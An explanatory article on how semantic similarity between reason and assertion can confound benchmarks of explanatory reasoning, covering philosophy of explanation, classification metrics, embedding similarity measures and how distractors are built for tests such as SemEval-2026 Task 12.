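# Semantic similarity as a confound in tests of reasoning: telling true explanations from merely related statements

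## Why a related statement can pass for an explanation

Many tests of reasoning ask a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to answer yes or no to whether one statement, the reason, explains another, the assertion. Other tests list several reasons and ask for the right one. An explanation is usually about the same things as what it explains, so the two tend to share many words. In both kinds of test, a model can therefore get answers right by favoring reasons that resemble the assertion, without judging whether they explain it.

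Take the assertion "The road is slippery this morning" and four possible reasons, all of them true:

| | Explains the assertion | Does not explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar wording | Ice covers the road this morning. | The road is busy this morning. |
| Dissimilar wording | Overnight rain froze before dawn. | The library closes at six. |

Suppose a test contains only items like the ice and the library. A model that can identify what makes roads slippery would accept the ice and reject the library, but so would a crude rule that accepts any reason containing the word "road". Both would get full marks, and adding more items of the same two kinds would not distinguish them.

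The busy road and the frozen rain separate them. The crude rule gets both wrong, accepting the busy road and rejecting the frozen rain. On a test with equal numbers of all four sorts, it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. If 90 items in 100 resemble the ice and the library, it scores 90 per cent. Adding busy-road items but no frozen-rain items lets a test writer catch a model that accepts statements too readily because they share words, but not one that misses explanations that use different words.

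The busy-road statement is a distractor, a wrong option that a test writer includes to attract test-takers who lack the ability being tested. In the test of ice and library items, similar wording is a confound because it varies together with the right answer, so nobody can tell from the score whether the model recognized the explanation or matched the wording. The crude rule is a shortcut, a way of earning marks without the ability being tested.

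A survey of machine learning research, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), gives a more formal version. Some features of an input are relevant to the task and others are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on one. The survey's running example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds by looking at the background. Part of that correlation comes from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Other correlations come from the way people collect data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Similarity between reason and assertion can have both origins. Real explanations of slippery roads do tend to mention roads, and a test writer who draws the wrong reasons at random from unrelated topics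 makes the correlation stronger still. (The survey would keep the word "confounder" for a common cause of two things, its meaning in causal statistics. "Confound" has the broader sense here.)

People use scores like these to say what AI systems can do, and to decide whether to trust a system's judgment about why a patient is ill or why a machine failed. Both uses depend on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about an ability. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for that paper and found that 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two conditions from measurement theory. Scores on tests of one ability should converge, and they should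 diverge from scores on tests of something else. A test of explanation fails the second condition if its scores simply follow word overlap.

### What explanation requires beyond a shared topic

To explain something, in the sense that matters here, is to say why it happens, whether it is a single event or a regular pattern. This is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the sense that philosophers of science study. Explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie is a different use of the term. Relatedness is a much weaker condition, since two statements are related if they share a topic. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, topic or wording as scored by a stated measure, and measures differ considerably in what they capture.

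A statement can share a topic with a fact, and even logically entail it, without explaining it. In the mid-twentieth century Carl Hempel proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of them a law of nature. In Wesley Salmon's counterexample, the premises are that all males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and that John Jones is a male who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and every sentence is on the same subject, but most people deny that the pills explain anything, since Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. The argument would therefore make a very good distractor in a test that asks people to identify explanations.

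Explanation also has a direction, and similarity, as programs usually compute it, has none: if one text is close to another, the other is equally close to it. (People are less consistent. They tend to find an ellipse more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse.) The standard illustration is a flagpole and its shadow. Sylvain Bromberger's original example was grander, as Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, point out: it concerned the Empire State Building. Let H be the height of the building, M the length of its shadow and θ the angle of the sun above the horizon. Then

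tan θ = H / M

When the sun is 60° above the horizon, a building 1,454 feet tall casts a shadow 839.5 feet long. You can use the same equation to calculate the building's height from the length of its shadow. But the height explains the shadow's length, not the other way around.

This suggests a simple check. Make two test items from the pair, one with the shadow as the assertion and the building as the reason, and one with the roles swapped. The right answers are yes and no. A symmetric similarity score is the same number for both items, so a rule that answers from that score alone must give the same answer twice, and gets exactly one of the two right. On a whole set of such reversed pairs it scores 50 per cent, however good the similarity measure is. (A model could still pass by some other shortcut, such as always treating shadows as effects.)

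Most accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, also require truth. Khalifa and colleagues call this the least remarkable of their conditions, though they require only approximate truth, since no real building stands at a perfect right angle to the street. Similarity does not depend on truth. "Ice covers the road this morning" is just as close to the assertion on a warm August day, when it is false.

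A model can reject a false reason without considering whether it would explain the assertion. If there is no ice on a road, for example, the model can reject ice as the reason the road is slippery without considering whether ice would make it slippery. The informative comparison is therefore between two kinds of pair in which both statements are true: explanatory pairs, where the reason explains the assertion, and related non-explanatory pairs, where the two share a topic but the reason does not explain the assertion. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) report results for true pairs separately for this purpose in *CLEAR-3K*, a benchmark built from school exam questions. "Explain" also has a looser sense, in which a false hypothesis "would have explained" the facts. A test has to make clear which sense it uses, or a model may lose marks for applying the other one.

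### Causal, mathematical and constitutive explanation

Salmon's diagnosis of the flagpole example was that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Not all explanation is causal, though benchmarks often use "causal" as a label for all of it. Liu and colleagues call their whole task causal, yet their sample explanatory pair is about geometry and involves no causation. Two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, so the other is 110°, because such angles always add up to 180°.

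Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reviews a dispute over whether mathematics can explain facts about the world. Nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Nobody could cross each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once because of the way the bridges connected the parts of the city, as Euler proved. Many philosophers count these as mathematical explanations. Michael Strevens disagrees, and holds that in the Königsberg case the mathematics only represents limits on causal processes. That reading is harder to extend to the strawberries, where the impossibility does not seem to come from any structure that influences a causal process.

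Mathematical explanations can also have a direction. At every moment, two points directly opposite each other on the equator have the same temperature. A theorem about continuous functions and the fact that temperature varies continuously around the globe together explain this, but the matching temperatures do not explain the theorem. Khalifa and colleagues use this case to argue that the direction of explanation cannot always come from causation.

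Ylikoski's *Causal and constitutive explanation compared* separates three questions about a glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. How it became fragile and why it broke are causal questions, whose answers cite earlier events. What makes it fragile is a constitutive question, whose answer cites the glass's molecules and the bonds between them, which exist at the same time as the fragility. Constitution also runs one way, because the parts and their arrangement make the glass fragile, not the reverse.

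Confusing these kinds of explanation produces wrong labels as well as loose vocabulary. "The factory cooled the glass badly" may be a true and relevant answer to how the glass became fragile, but the wrong sort of answer to what makes it fragile now. "Why is the glass fragile?" can mean either question, so two careful people could label the same pair differently. And if a test groups all three kinds of explanation as causal reasoning, a model that is good at school geometry can get a fairly good "causal" score with a weak grasp of causes.

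### Scoring yes and no answers

Suppose a test has 100 items, 60 explanatory pairs and 40 related non-explanatory pairs, and a model answers yes or no to each. A confusion matrix sorts the answers by what was right and what the model said. The numbers here are invented:

| | Model says yes | Model says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason explains (60) | 48 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) |
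| Reason does not explain (40) | 16 false positives (FP) | 24 true negatives (TN) |

Explanatory accuracy is the share of explanatory pairs that the model accepts, TP / (TP + FN), which here is 48/60, or 0.80. Rejection accuracy is the share of non-explanatory pairs that it rejects, TN / (TN + FP), which here is 24/40, or 0.60. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.72.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four cells into one number. It is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

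MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, a coin toss averages 0, and a model that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. For the matrix above, the numerator is 48 × 24 − 16 × 12 = 960 and the denominator is about 2,352, so the MCC is 0.41.

A model that labels every pair as explanatory is right on all 60 explanatory pairs and wrong on the 40 others, so its explanatory accuracy is 1.00 and its rejection accuracy is 0. Its plain accuracy is 0.60 only because 60 of the 100 pairs are explanatory, though that score could be mistaken for modest competence. The formula for MCC gives 0/0, because the model never rejects a pair. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing each empty cell with a small number ε. As ε shrinks, the numerator shrinks in proportion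 to ε and the denominator only in proportion to its square root, so the ratio goes to 0. The model therefore gets an MCC of 0, which is appropriate because it doesn't distinguish explanatory pairs from the others.

MCC has oddities of its own, and they matter when models differ in how readily they say yes. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, rewrite the formula with φ for the share of explanatory pairs in the test and β for the share of items to which the model says yes:

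MCC = √[φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β)] × (explanatory accuracy + rejection accuracy − 1)

So MCC depends on the mix of pairs in the test as well as on the model. If a model's accuracies stay at 0.80 and 0.60 but the test has 90 explanatory pairs and 10 others, its MCC falls from 0.41 to 0.28. Comparing MCCs across benchmarks with different mixes is therefore risky.

The other oddity concerns β. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) objects that MCC favours lopsided decisions. Go back to the 60 and 40 items and imagine a more permissive model, which accepts 57 of the explanatory pairs and also 22 of the non-explanatory ones:

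| Model | Explanatory accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Accuracy | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Permissive | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Always yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

The permissive model's two accuracies add up to 1.40, the same as the first model's. Its MCC is higher, even though it accepts more than half of the statements that explain nothing. For anyone worried about models accepting merely related statements, MCC ranks these two models in the wrong order. Chicco and colleagues, who recommend MCC, concede that no single number can be as informative as the whole confusion matrix. It is sensible to report explanatory accuracy, rejection accuracy and the mix of items alongside MCC.

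Even the whole matrix does not protect against the confound. On a test made only of items like the ice and the library, the rule that looks for the word "road" has an explanatory accuracy of 1.00, a rejection accuracy of 1.00 and an MCC of 1. On a test with equal numbers of all four sorts of item, both accuracies drop to 0.50 and the MCC drops to 0. Since the rule is the same on both tests, explaining the change requires knowing how similar the statements in each pair were.

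## How similarity is measured and what the measures miss

The similarity of statements in a test is measured by giving each pair a score. One method counts the words the two statements share. Another uses data on which words tend to appear in the same texts. The most common method now uses a neural network to convert each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. These methods can rank the same pairs in different orders.

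### Word overlap

Jaccard overlap is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. "The road is slippery this morning" has six words, and so does "Ice covers the road this morning". They share four (the, road, this, morning) and use eight between them, so their overlap is 4/8, or 0.50. The same sum for all four reasons in the slippery-road example gives:

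| Reason | Explains the assertion? | Overlap, all words | Overlap without "the", "is", "this", "at", "before" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice covers the road this morning. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The road is busy this morning. | No | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overnight rain froze before dawn. | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The library closes at six. | No | 0.10 | 0 |

The busy road scores highest, and the frozen rain scores lower than the library, which shares the word "the" with the assertion. Dropping common words removes that oddity but also changes the other scores, so anyone who reports an overlap should say which words they counted.

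Jaccard overlap treats "dawn" and "morning" as entirely different. It also ignores word order, so "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" have an overlap of 1.

### Latent semantic analysis

Latent semantic analysis deals with the synonym problem by counting which words occur in which texts. Take a tiny collection of three texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
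| ice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| frost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| slippery | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| library | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| books | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Ice" and "frost" never occur together, so their rows have nothing in common. The next step, singular value decomposition, redescribes the table along new axes and ranks them by how much of the table each one accounts for. Here the strongest axis combines texts 1 and 2, the second is text 3, and the weakest is the difference between texts 1 and 2. The method keeps the strongest axes and discards the rest. If we keep two, "ice" and "frost" are both at (0.71, 0), because only the discarded axis separated them, and "library" is at (0, 1). Real systems use thousands of texts and typically keep a few hundred axes. They place a sentence by adding up the positions of its words, so the judge and the scientist are still interchangeable.

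"Slippery" ends up at (1.41, 0), in exactly the same direction as "ice". The method cannot distinguish ice being similar to frost from ice making roads slippery.

### Similarity and relatedness

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a set of word pairs, to separate similarity from relatedness. Coffee and cups are related because they go together in life and in language, but they aren't similar the way a cup and a mug are. In WordSim-353, an older and widely used set, coffee and cup scored 6.8 out of 10 for similarity, higher than car and train. Its raters judged "similarity" on a scale whose top was described as "very closely related". For SimLex-999, 500 native English speakers rated similarity alone, and they gave low scores to strongly associated pairs such as movie and theater. Every model that Hill and colleagues tested, including latent semantic analysis, captured association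 better than similarity. *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish word set, includes separate similarity and relatedness ratings for each pair, so researchers can check a model against each.

Explanations often connect things that are related but not similar. Hill and colleagues list robbery and jail as an associated pair, and it scores 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for closeness in a taxonomy of concepts. Yet a robbery may well explain why someone is in jail. So when a paper reports that explanations have high "semantic similarity" to what they explain, the score alone doesn't show whether the reasons nearly restate the assertions or just draw on the same topic.

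### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. Training usually pulls together the vectors of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases, and pushes others apart. The usual score for two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

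Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96 because only direction matters. The vector (4, −3) is at right angles to a, so their cosine is 0. Vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

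Modern embedding models take word order into account, so they could in principle distinguish the judge's sentence from the scientist's. Researchers have tested to what extent the models do this and how they handle negation.

### Negation, swapped roles, length and subject matter

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine embedding models the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase (0.94 against 0.82 in one case), and the ninth scored them equal. But for the pairs in a large set of sentences that people had rated above 0.8, the models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation about 77 per cent of the time.

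In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) changed one thing in an English text and tested whether embedding models still placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. No model got every case right. Negation was easier to detect than the other three changes, which were swapped roles, antonyms and more general words ("bird" for "penguin").

I think these results are compatible, because wording has a different effect in each test. Cao's negated headline shares nearly all its words with the original and the paraphrase does not, so wording favors the wrong answer. When the comparison text is in another language, wording favors neither answer. The models do register "not", but shared wording can outweigh it.

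A change of style can lower similarity more than a change of fact. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared 8,327 texts with near-copies that had one fact changed (such as beryllium for magnesium) and with faithful rewrites in another style. The average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. Length is part of the reason, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least, the near-copies scored 0.12 higher on average.

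*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with versions that swapped the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four language models studied, the swapped version had a higher cosine similarity to the original than the passive did, whereas people rated the passive as closer. The models had been trained only to predict words, not to compare sentences. Some components of one model did track who did what, so the information was present but had little influence on the cosine.

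Small changes also affect similarity scores less in longer texts. Michail and colleagues changed only one sentence even when the text was a paragraph, and accuracy was about 15 per cent lower on paragraphs than on single sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.

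Shared subject matter raises all the similarity scores in a field. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), texts on one subject typically have cosines within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other even when they express opposite sentiments. In a benchmark that mixes school subjects, chemistry items might have both higher cosines and more explanatory pairs than history items. Similarity would then be a confound across the whole test, even if it isn't one within either subject. Comparing items within each subject avoids this problem.

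Embeddings carry some information about logic. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the model that Adeola started from gave an average cosine of 0.52 when the first sentence entails the second, 0.43 when it neither entails nor contradicts it, and 0.30 when it contradicts it. But entailment, like explanation, has a direction, which a symmetric score misses. For example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is ...", but the reverse is not true. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for formal categories, a model can do well at similarity without reliably separating statements that obey a set of logical constraints from statements that violate them.

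One response is to use a model trained to judge entailment. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (Cheng, 2026) uses one to group lines of reasoning about puzzles such as murder mysteries, because lines of reasoning that support different hypotheses often share most of the story. But a statement can entail another without explaining it, as in the example of the man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant.

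These blind spots matter less when the goal is to find shortcuts. A measure that responds to topic and ignores "not" is quite good at detecting whether a model accepts any reason on the right topic. A measure that could tell explanations from related statements would be useless for this, because it would track the ability to recognize explanations as well as the shortcut.

### The dispute over cosine similarity

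In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised a more basic objection, that the cosines of learned vectors can be arbitrary. Their argument concerns systems that make predictions from dot products, such as predicting how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Two films with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 3 leaves every dot product between a user and a film unchanged, and so every prediction. But the two film vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Rescaling the second entries in the same way instead gives −0.8. Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective does not favor any of these scalings over another.

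Their proof covers linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as is usual for sentence embeddings. Normalizing the vectors after training does not fix the problem.

Bouhsine's reply seems right about arbitrariness, but it does not show that the resulting angles reflect meaning. Adeola trained a model directly on cosine similarity, using altered near-copies as counterexamples, and the altered copy still scored higher than the faithful rewrite in about 70 per cent of test cases.

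Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, raise a different objection to cosine similarity: a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that two vectors hold different information. They extracted vectors for the same sentences in several ways. In two of four networks, two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles, yet performed about equally well on a large set of language tasks. However, they compared different encodings of the same sentence, so their result bears only indirectly on comparing two sentences with one encoder.

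### Three quantities called similarity

Papers on test items use "similarity" for at least three things: how close a reason is to the assertion, how close a wrong option is to the question, and how close a wrong option is to the correct answer. Take the question "Why is the road slippery this morning?" and three options, scored by Jaccard overlap on all words:

| Option | Overlap with the question | Overlap with the correct answer |
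| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight rain froze before dawn. (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| The road is busy this morning. | 0.63 | 0 |
| Overnight buses stopped before dawn. | 0 | 0.43 |

Which distractor counts as "similar" depends on the column. A model that picks whatever resembles the question will choose the busy road, not the buses. The buses might mislead someone who vaguely remembers that the answer involved something overnight.

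A test-taker can compare each option with the question without knowing the subject. Comparing an option with the correct answer requires knowing which option is correct, so that similarity cannot serve directly as a shortcut. A test-taker could still pick the option most like all the others, a familiar trick in badly written exams. If a study finds that distractors similar to the correct answer make a test harder, this may be because ruling them out takes finer knowledge. The result is weak evidence that models match options to the question. Neither this result nor evidence of such matching would show what happens when a model sees one assertion and one reason, with no alternative to compare.

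*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) distinguishes symmetric comparisons, between two texts of the same kind, from asymmetric ones, such as between a short query and the long passage that answers it. Models trained mainly on symmetric comparisons do not automatically do well on asymmetric ones. An assertion and a reason are both statements, as two answer options usually are, but a question and an option are different kinds of text. A model that measures similarity well for the first two pairs may therefore be less reliable for the third.

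### What a cosine of 0.59 means

Liu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.590 between assertion and reason for the explanatory pairs that one language model, Phi-4-14B, accepted. Cosines don't follow the scale that people use to rate sentence pairs, where 0.6 means roughly equivalent, with some important information different or missing. In Cao's tests, the E5 family of embedding models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people had rated below 0.2. For those models, 0.59 would be low even for unrelated sentences.

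The usual explanation is anisotropy, meaning that the vectors point in roughly the same direction instead of spreading out. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports cosines of 0.4 to 0.7 between unrelated texts for one widely used family of networks. Further training can also shift all the scores. After Adeola's training, the sentence pairs that had averaged 0.52, 0.43 and 0.30 averaged 0.89, 0.86 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.59 was above the average for entailment before the training and well below the average for contradiction after it.

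Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 can be weak evidence that two texts have the same meaning. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers to Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. The average cosine was above 0.99 for every model, while a standard measure of word overlap stayed below 8 per cent. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models kept the meaning and changed the words. But an entailment model classed 86 to 90 per cent of the pairs as neutral, meaning that neither text followed from or contradicted the other. It seems at least as likely that this encoder gives nearly every pair of texts a cosine of about 0.99. Pairing each answer with the summary for a different question would show whether it does.

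The same check would help interpret the score of 0.59. Shuffling the reasons among assertions in the same subject, then scoring the mismatched pairs and a set of paraphrases, would show where 0.59 falls between the two. Differences between groups of items scored by one model are also easier to interpret than any single value.

The analysis is then worth repeating with a second embedding model. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a test of scrambled expressions in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, replacing the embedding model, the entailment model and other parts of their scoring in turn. The resulting rankings of the tested language models correlated with the original rankings at 0.84 to 0.93.

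Two embedding models can share a weakness, however, as Cao's nine did on the polar bear headline. Word overlap is cruder, but it involves no training and anyone can check it by hand. If explanatory pairs score higher on both embedding models and on word overlap, shared wording is probably part of the reason. If they score higher on both models but not on overlap, topic or synonyms are the more likely reason. A difference that appears with only one embedding model may come from how that model was trained.

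## How wrong but related statements are built

A test of explanation needs reasons that are on topic but wrong. On-topic candidates are easy to find, since a program can rank thousands by similarity in seconds. Making sure they are wrong is harder, increasingly so the more related they are.

### Truly wrong and challenging

He, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?*, require each distractor to be "true-negative", meaning wrong, and "challenging", meaning close in meaning to the right answer. Their test hides the adjective in sentences such as "My client is as innocent as a newborn lamb" and asks a model to choose among innocent, delicious, legal and guilty. "Delicious" is related to lamb, "legal" is related to client, and "guilty" is the opposite of the right answer, but none of them makes sense in the sentence.

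The two requirements pull against each other. Suppose the right answer to "Why is the road slippery this morning?" is "Ice covers the road this morning", and a test writer ranks five candidate distractors by their Jaccard overlap with it, counting all words:

| Candidate | Overlap with the right answer | Truly wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black ice covers the road this morning. | 0.86 | No |
| Frost covers the road this morning. | 0.71 | No |
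| Water covers the road this morning. | 0.71 | Arguable |
| The road is busy this morning. | 0.50 | Yes |
| The library closes at six. | 0.10 | Yes |

A program that keeps the top three candidates keeps two right answers and a debatable one, since water also makes roads slippery, though less so. The clearly wrong candidates are at the bottom. Statements very close in meaning to a right answer are often right themselves, so ranking by similarity finds related statements but makes them less likely to be wrong. People then have to check the results, and they find more borderline cases as similarity rises.

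### The simile procedure

He et al. took 1,633 sentences containing similes from general English text and from quizzes that teachers had posted online. They gathered candidate distractors from four parts of each simile: the subject (such as "client"), the thing it is compared to (such as "lamb"), the verb and the adjective. For the adjective, they took opposites from dictionaries of word relations. For the other three parts, they took typical properties from a database of everyday knowledge and from a model trained to extend such databases. They also added the adjectives and adverbs that most often accompany each part in Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

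Next they put each candidate into the sentence and ran the result through RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They took one vector for the whole sentence and one for the inserted word, joined the two, and computed the cosine similarity between the combined vector and the corresponding one for the original sentence. The three candidates with the highest similarity became the distractors.

Finally, three people checked each distractor. The published rule is to replace a distractor if "more than two annotators" are uncertain about it. Taken literally, that means all three, so a distractor that two people doubted would stay in. One sample item describes a baby brother "as ___ as a button", with the options red, tiny, cute and hot. The answer is "cute", but "tiny" is arguably also right.

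The procedure made simple association unreliable on part of the test. He and colleagues tried four older methods that choose the adjective mainly by how strongly it is associated with the other parts of the simile. On the general text, these methods scored 27 to 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The low scores make sense if the distractors come from those same parts, because "delicious" is at least as close to "lamb" as "innocent" is. On the teachers' quizzes, the same methods scored 35 to 54 per cent, perhaps because quizzes use more stock phrases such as "busy as a bee". RoBERTa-large scored 79 per cent on the general text and 87 per cent on the quizzes, while people scored 88 and 94 per cent.

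When the team replaced the thing compared (the lamb) with a marker for an unknown word, RoBERTa-large still got 70 per cent of the general sentences right. The rest of the sentence was often enough to rule out the distractors, so not all of the 79 per cent came from understanding comparisons.

### Causes of news events: SemEval-2026 Task 12

SemEval is a yearly series of language processing competitions. One of its 2026 tasks, Abductive Event Reasoning, is about why events in the news happened. (Abduction is reasoning from a fact to its best explanation.) In *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. This is a different Cao from the author of the negation tests. Each question gives a target event, a set of news documents and four options, and the task is to pick every option that is a direct cause. The 2,831 questions cover 60 topics, with about 20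 documents per topic.

The organizers searched Google News for reports from 2016 to 2025 and added documents that matched related keywords but concerned other events. GPT-4.1 extracted sentences describing events, and GPT-4.5 merged duplicates and arranged the events on a timeline for each topic. People checked both steps, which left 865 events.

For each target event, every earlier event on its timeline was a possible cause. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored each pair from 0 to 100 for causality, and the organizers used the spread of the three scores to spot uncertain pairs. Three people then independently labeled each remaining pair as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. The organizers used the majority label and dropped the pair if all three labels differed.

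The wrong options come from three pools:

| Pool | What it contains | Why the option counts as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later events | Consequences and follow-ups of the target | A cause cannot come after its effect |
| Shared names or keywords | Events that mention the same people, places or things | The event did not bring about the target |
| Background factors | Events with low causality scores, typically long-term conditions or indirect causes | The event is not a direct cause |

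Dates are enough to rule out a later event, but not a background factor, which may well have helped bring about the target. The organizers give the example of a flood, where heavy rain is the direct cause and global warming is a background factor.

The sample question is about Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister who was shot dead in 2022. Its target event is "Videos of the assassination circulated on social media."

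| Option | Words shared with the target | Right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shooter used a handmade gun. | the | No |
| Security arrested the suspected gunman, Tetsuya Yamagami. | the | No |
| Shinzo Abe became the deputy chief cabinet secretary in the early 2000s. | the | No |
| A man fired twice at Shinzo Abe. | none | Yes |

The right answer is the only option that shares no words with the target, so a rule that counts shared words gets this question wrong. The arrest came after the shooting, and the cabinet post came two decades before it. The handmade gun is harder to reject because it is a detail of the same shooting that the right answer describes. You have to see that the videos would have circulated whatever gun the man used.

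But a model might still get the answer by matching meanings instead of words. The target mentions "the assassination", and the right option comes closest to describing one, so the model could pick it without reasoning about why videos spread.

### Annotator agreement and remote causes

Cao and colleagues measured how well their three annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

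An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and labels assigned at random average 0. The annotators' alpha was 0.51. In the simplest version of alpha, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, this means they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. The organizers call this moderate agreement.

The annotators judged only earlier events as possible causes, so the figure excludes later events and describes the pairs that needed judgment. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, as when two people call a cause strong and the third calls it moderate. But some "wrong" options may be events that one annotator in three considered a cause. The risk is greatest for background factors, because people can agree that an event contributed and still disagree about whether it did so directly. Low scores from the models also help to define this pool.

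Whether an option counts as wrong can depend on where the line is drawn between direct and remote causes. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) reproduces a question about China's criticism of Japan's plan to release wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. One wrong option is that the plant's operator has used water to cool the fuel rods since 2011. This is a remote cause of the criticism, because without the cooling water there would have been no wastewater to release.

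In the other question, the target event is that Taliban fighters spread across the streets of Kabul. The official answer is that US troops had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan in early July, but 12 of 14 models chose the option that President Ashraf Ghani had fled the country. This time the official answer is the more remote cause, and Karafyllis and colleagues describe the models' choice as a bias toward the nearest cause. But the task asks for the most direct cause, and the troop withdrawal is related to the fighters in Kabul much as global warming is related to the flood, so the models' answer seems at least as good as the official one.

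The answer key doesn't always lean this way. Karafyllis and colleagues found that in two of the nine hardest questions, models preferred the more distant cause and lost marks for it. They attributed the difficulty of another, about fires in the Amazon, to ambiguous annotation.

### Scores and errors

Before the competition, Cao and colleagues tried three models on 200 questions, with either the full documents or short summaries:

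| Model | Full documents | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.7 | 60.7 |
| GLM-4 | 58.1 | 60.4 |

They conclude that related but non-causal events mislead models more when the models see everything than when they see summaries. That may be true, but the summaries were also much shorter, and the scores do not show whether a model was misled by a related event or lost track of the evidence.

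In the competition, 19 ranked systems scored between 0.30 and 0.95. An answer gets 1 point if it matches the official set exactly, half a point if it contains some of the right options and no wrong ones, and nothing if it contains any wrong option. This rewards caution. Suppose you are sure of one option, have ruled out two, and think the fourth is right with probability p. The expected scores are:

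Leave the fourth out: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2

Include it: p × 1 = p

Including an option raises the expected score only if the probability p that it is a cause is above 2/3. A system that puts this probability at 60 per cent should therefore leave the option out.

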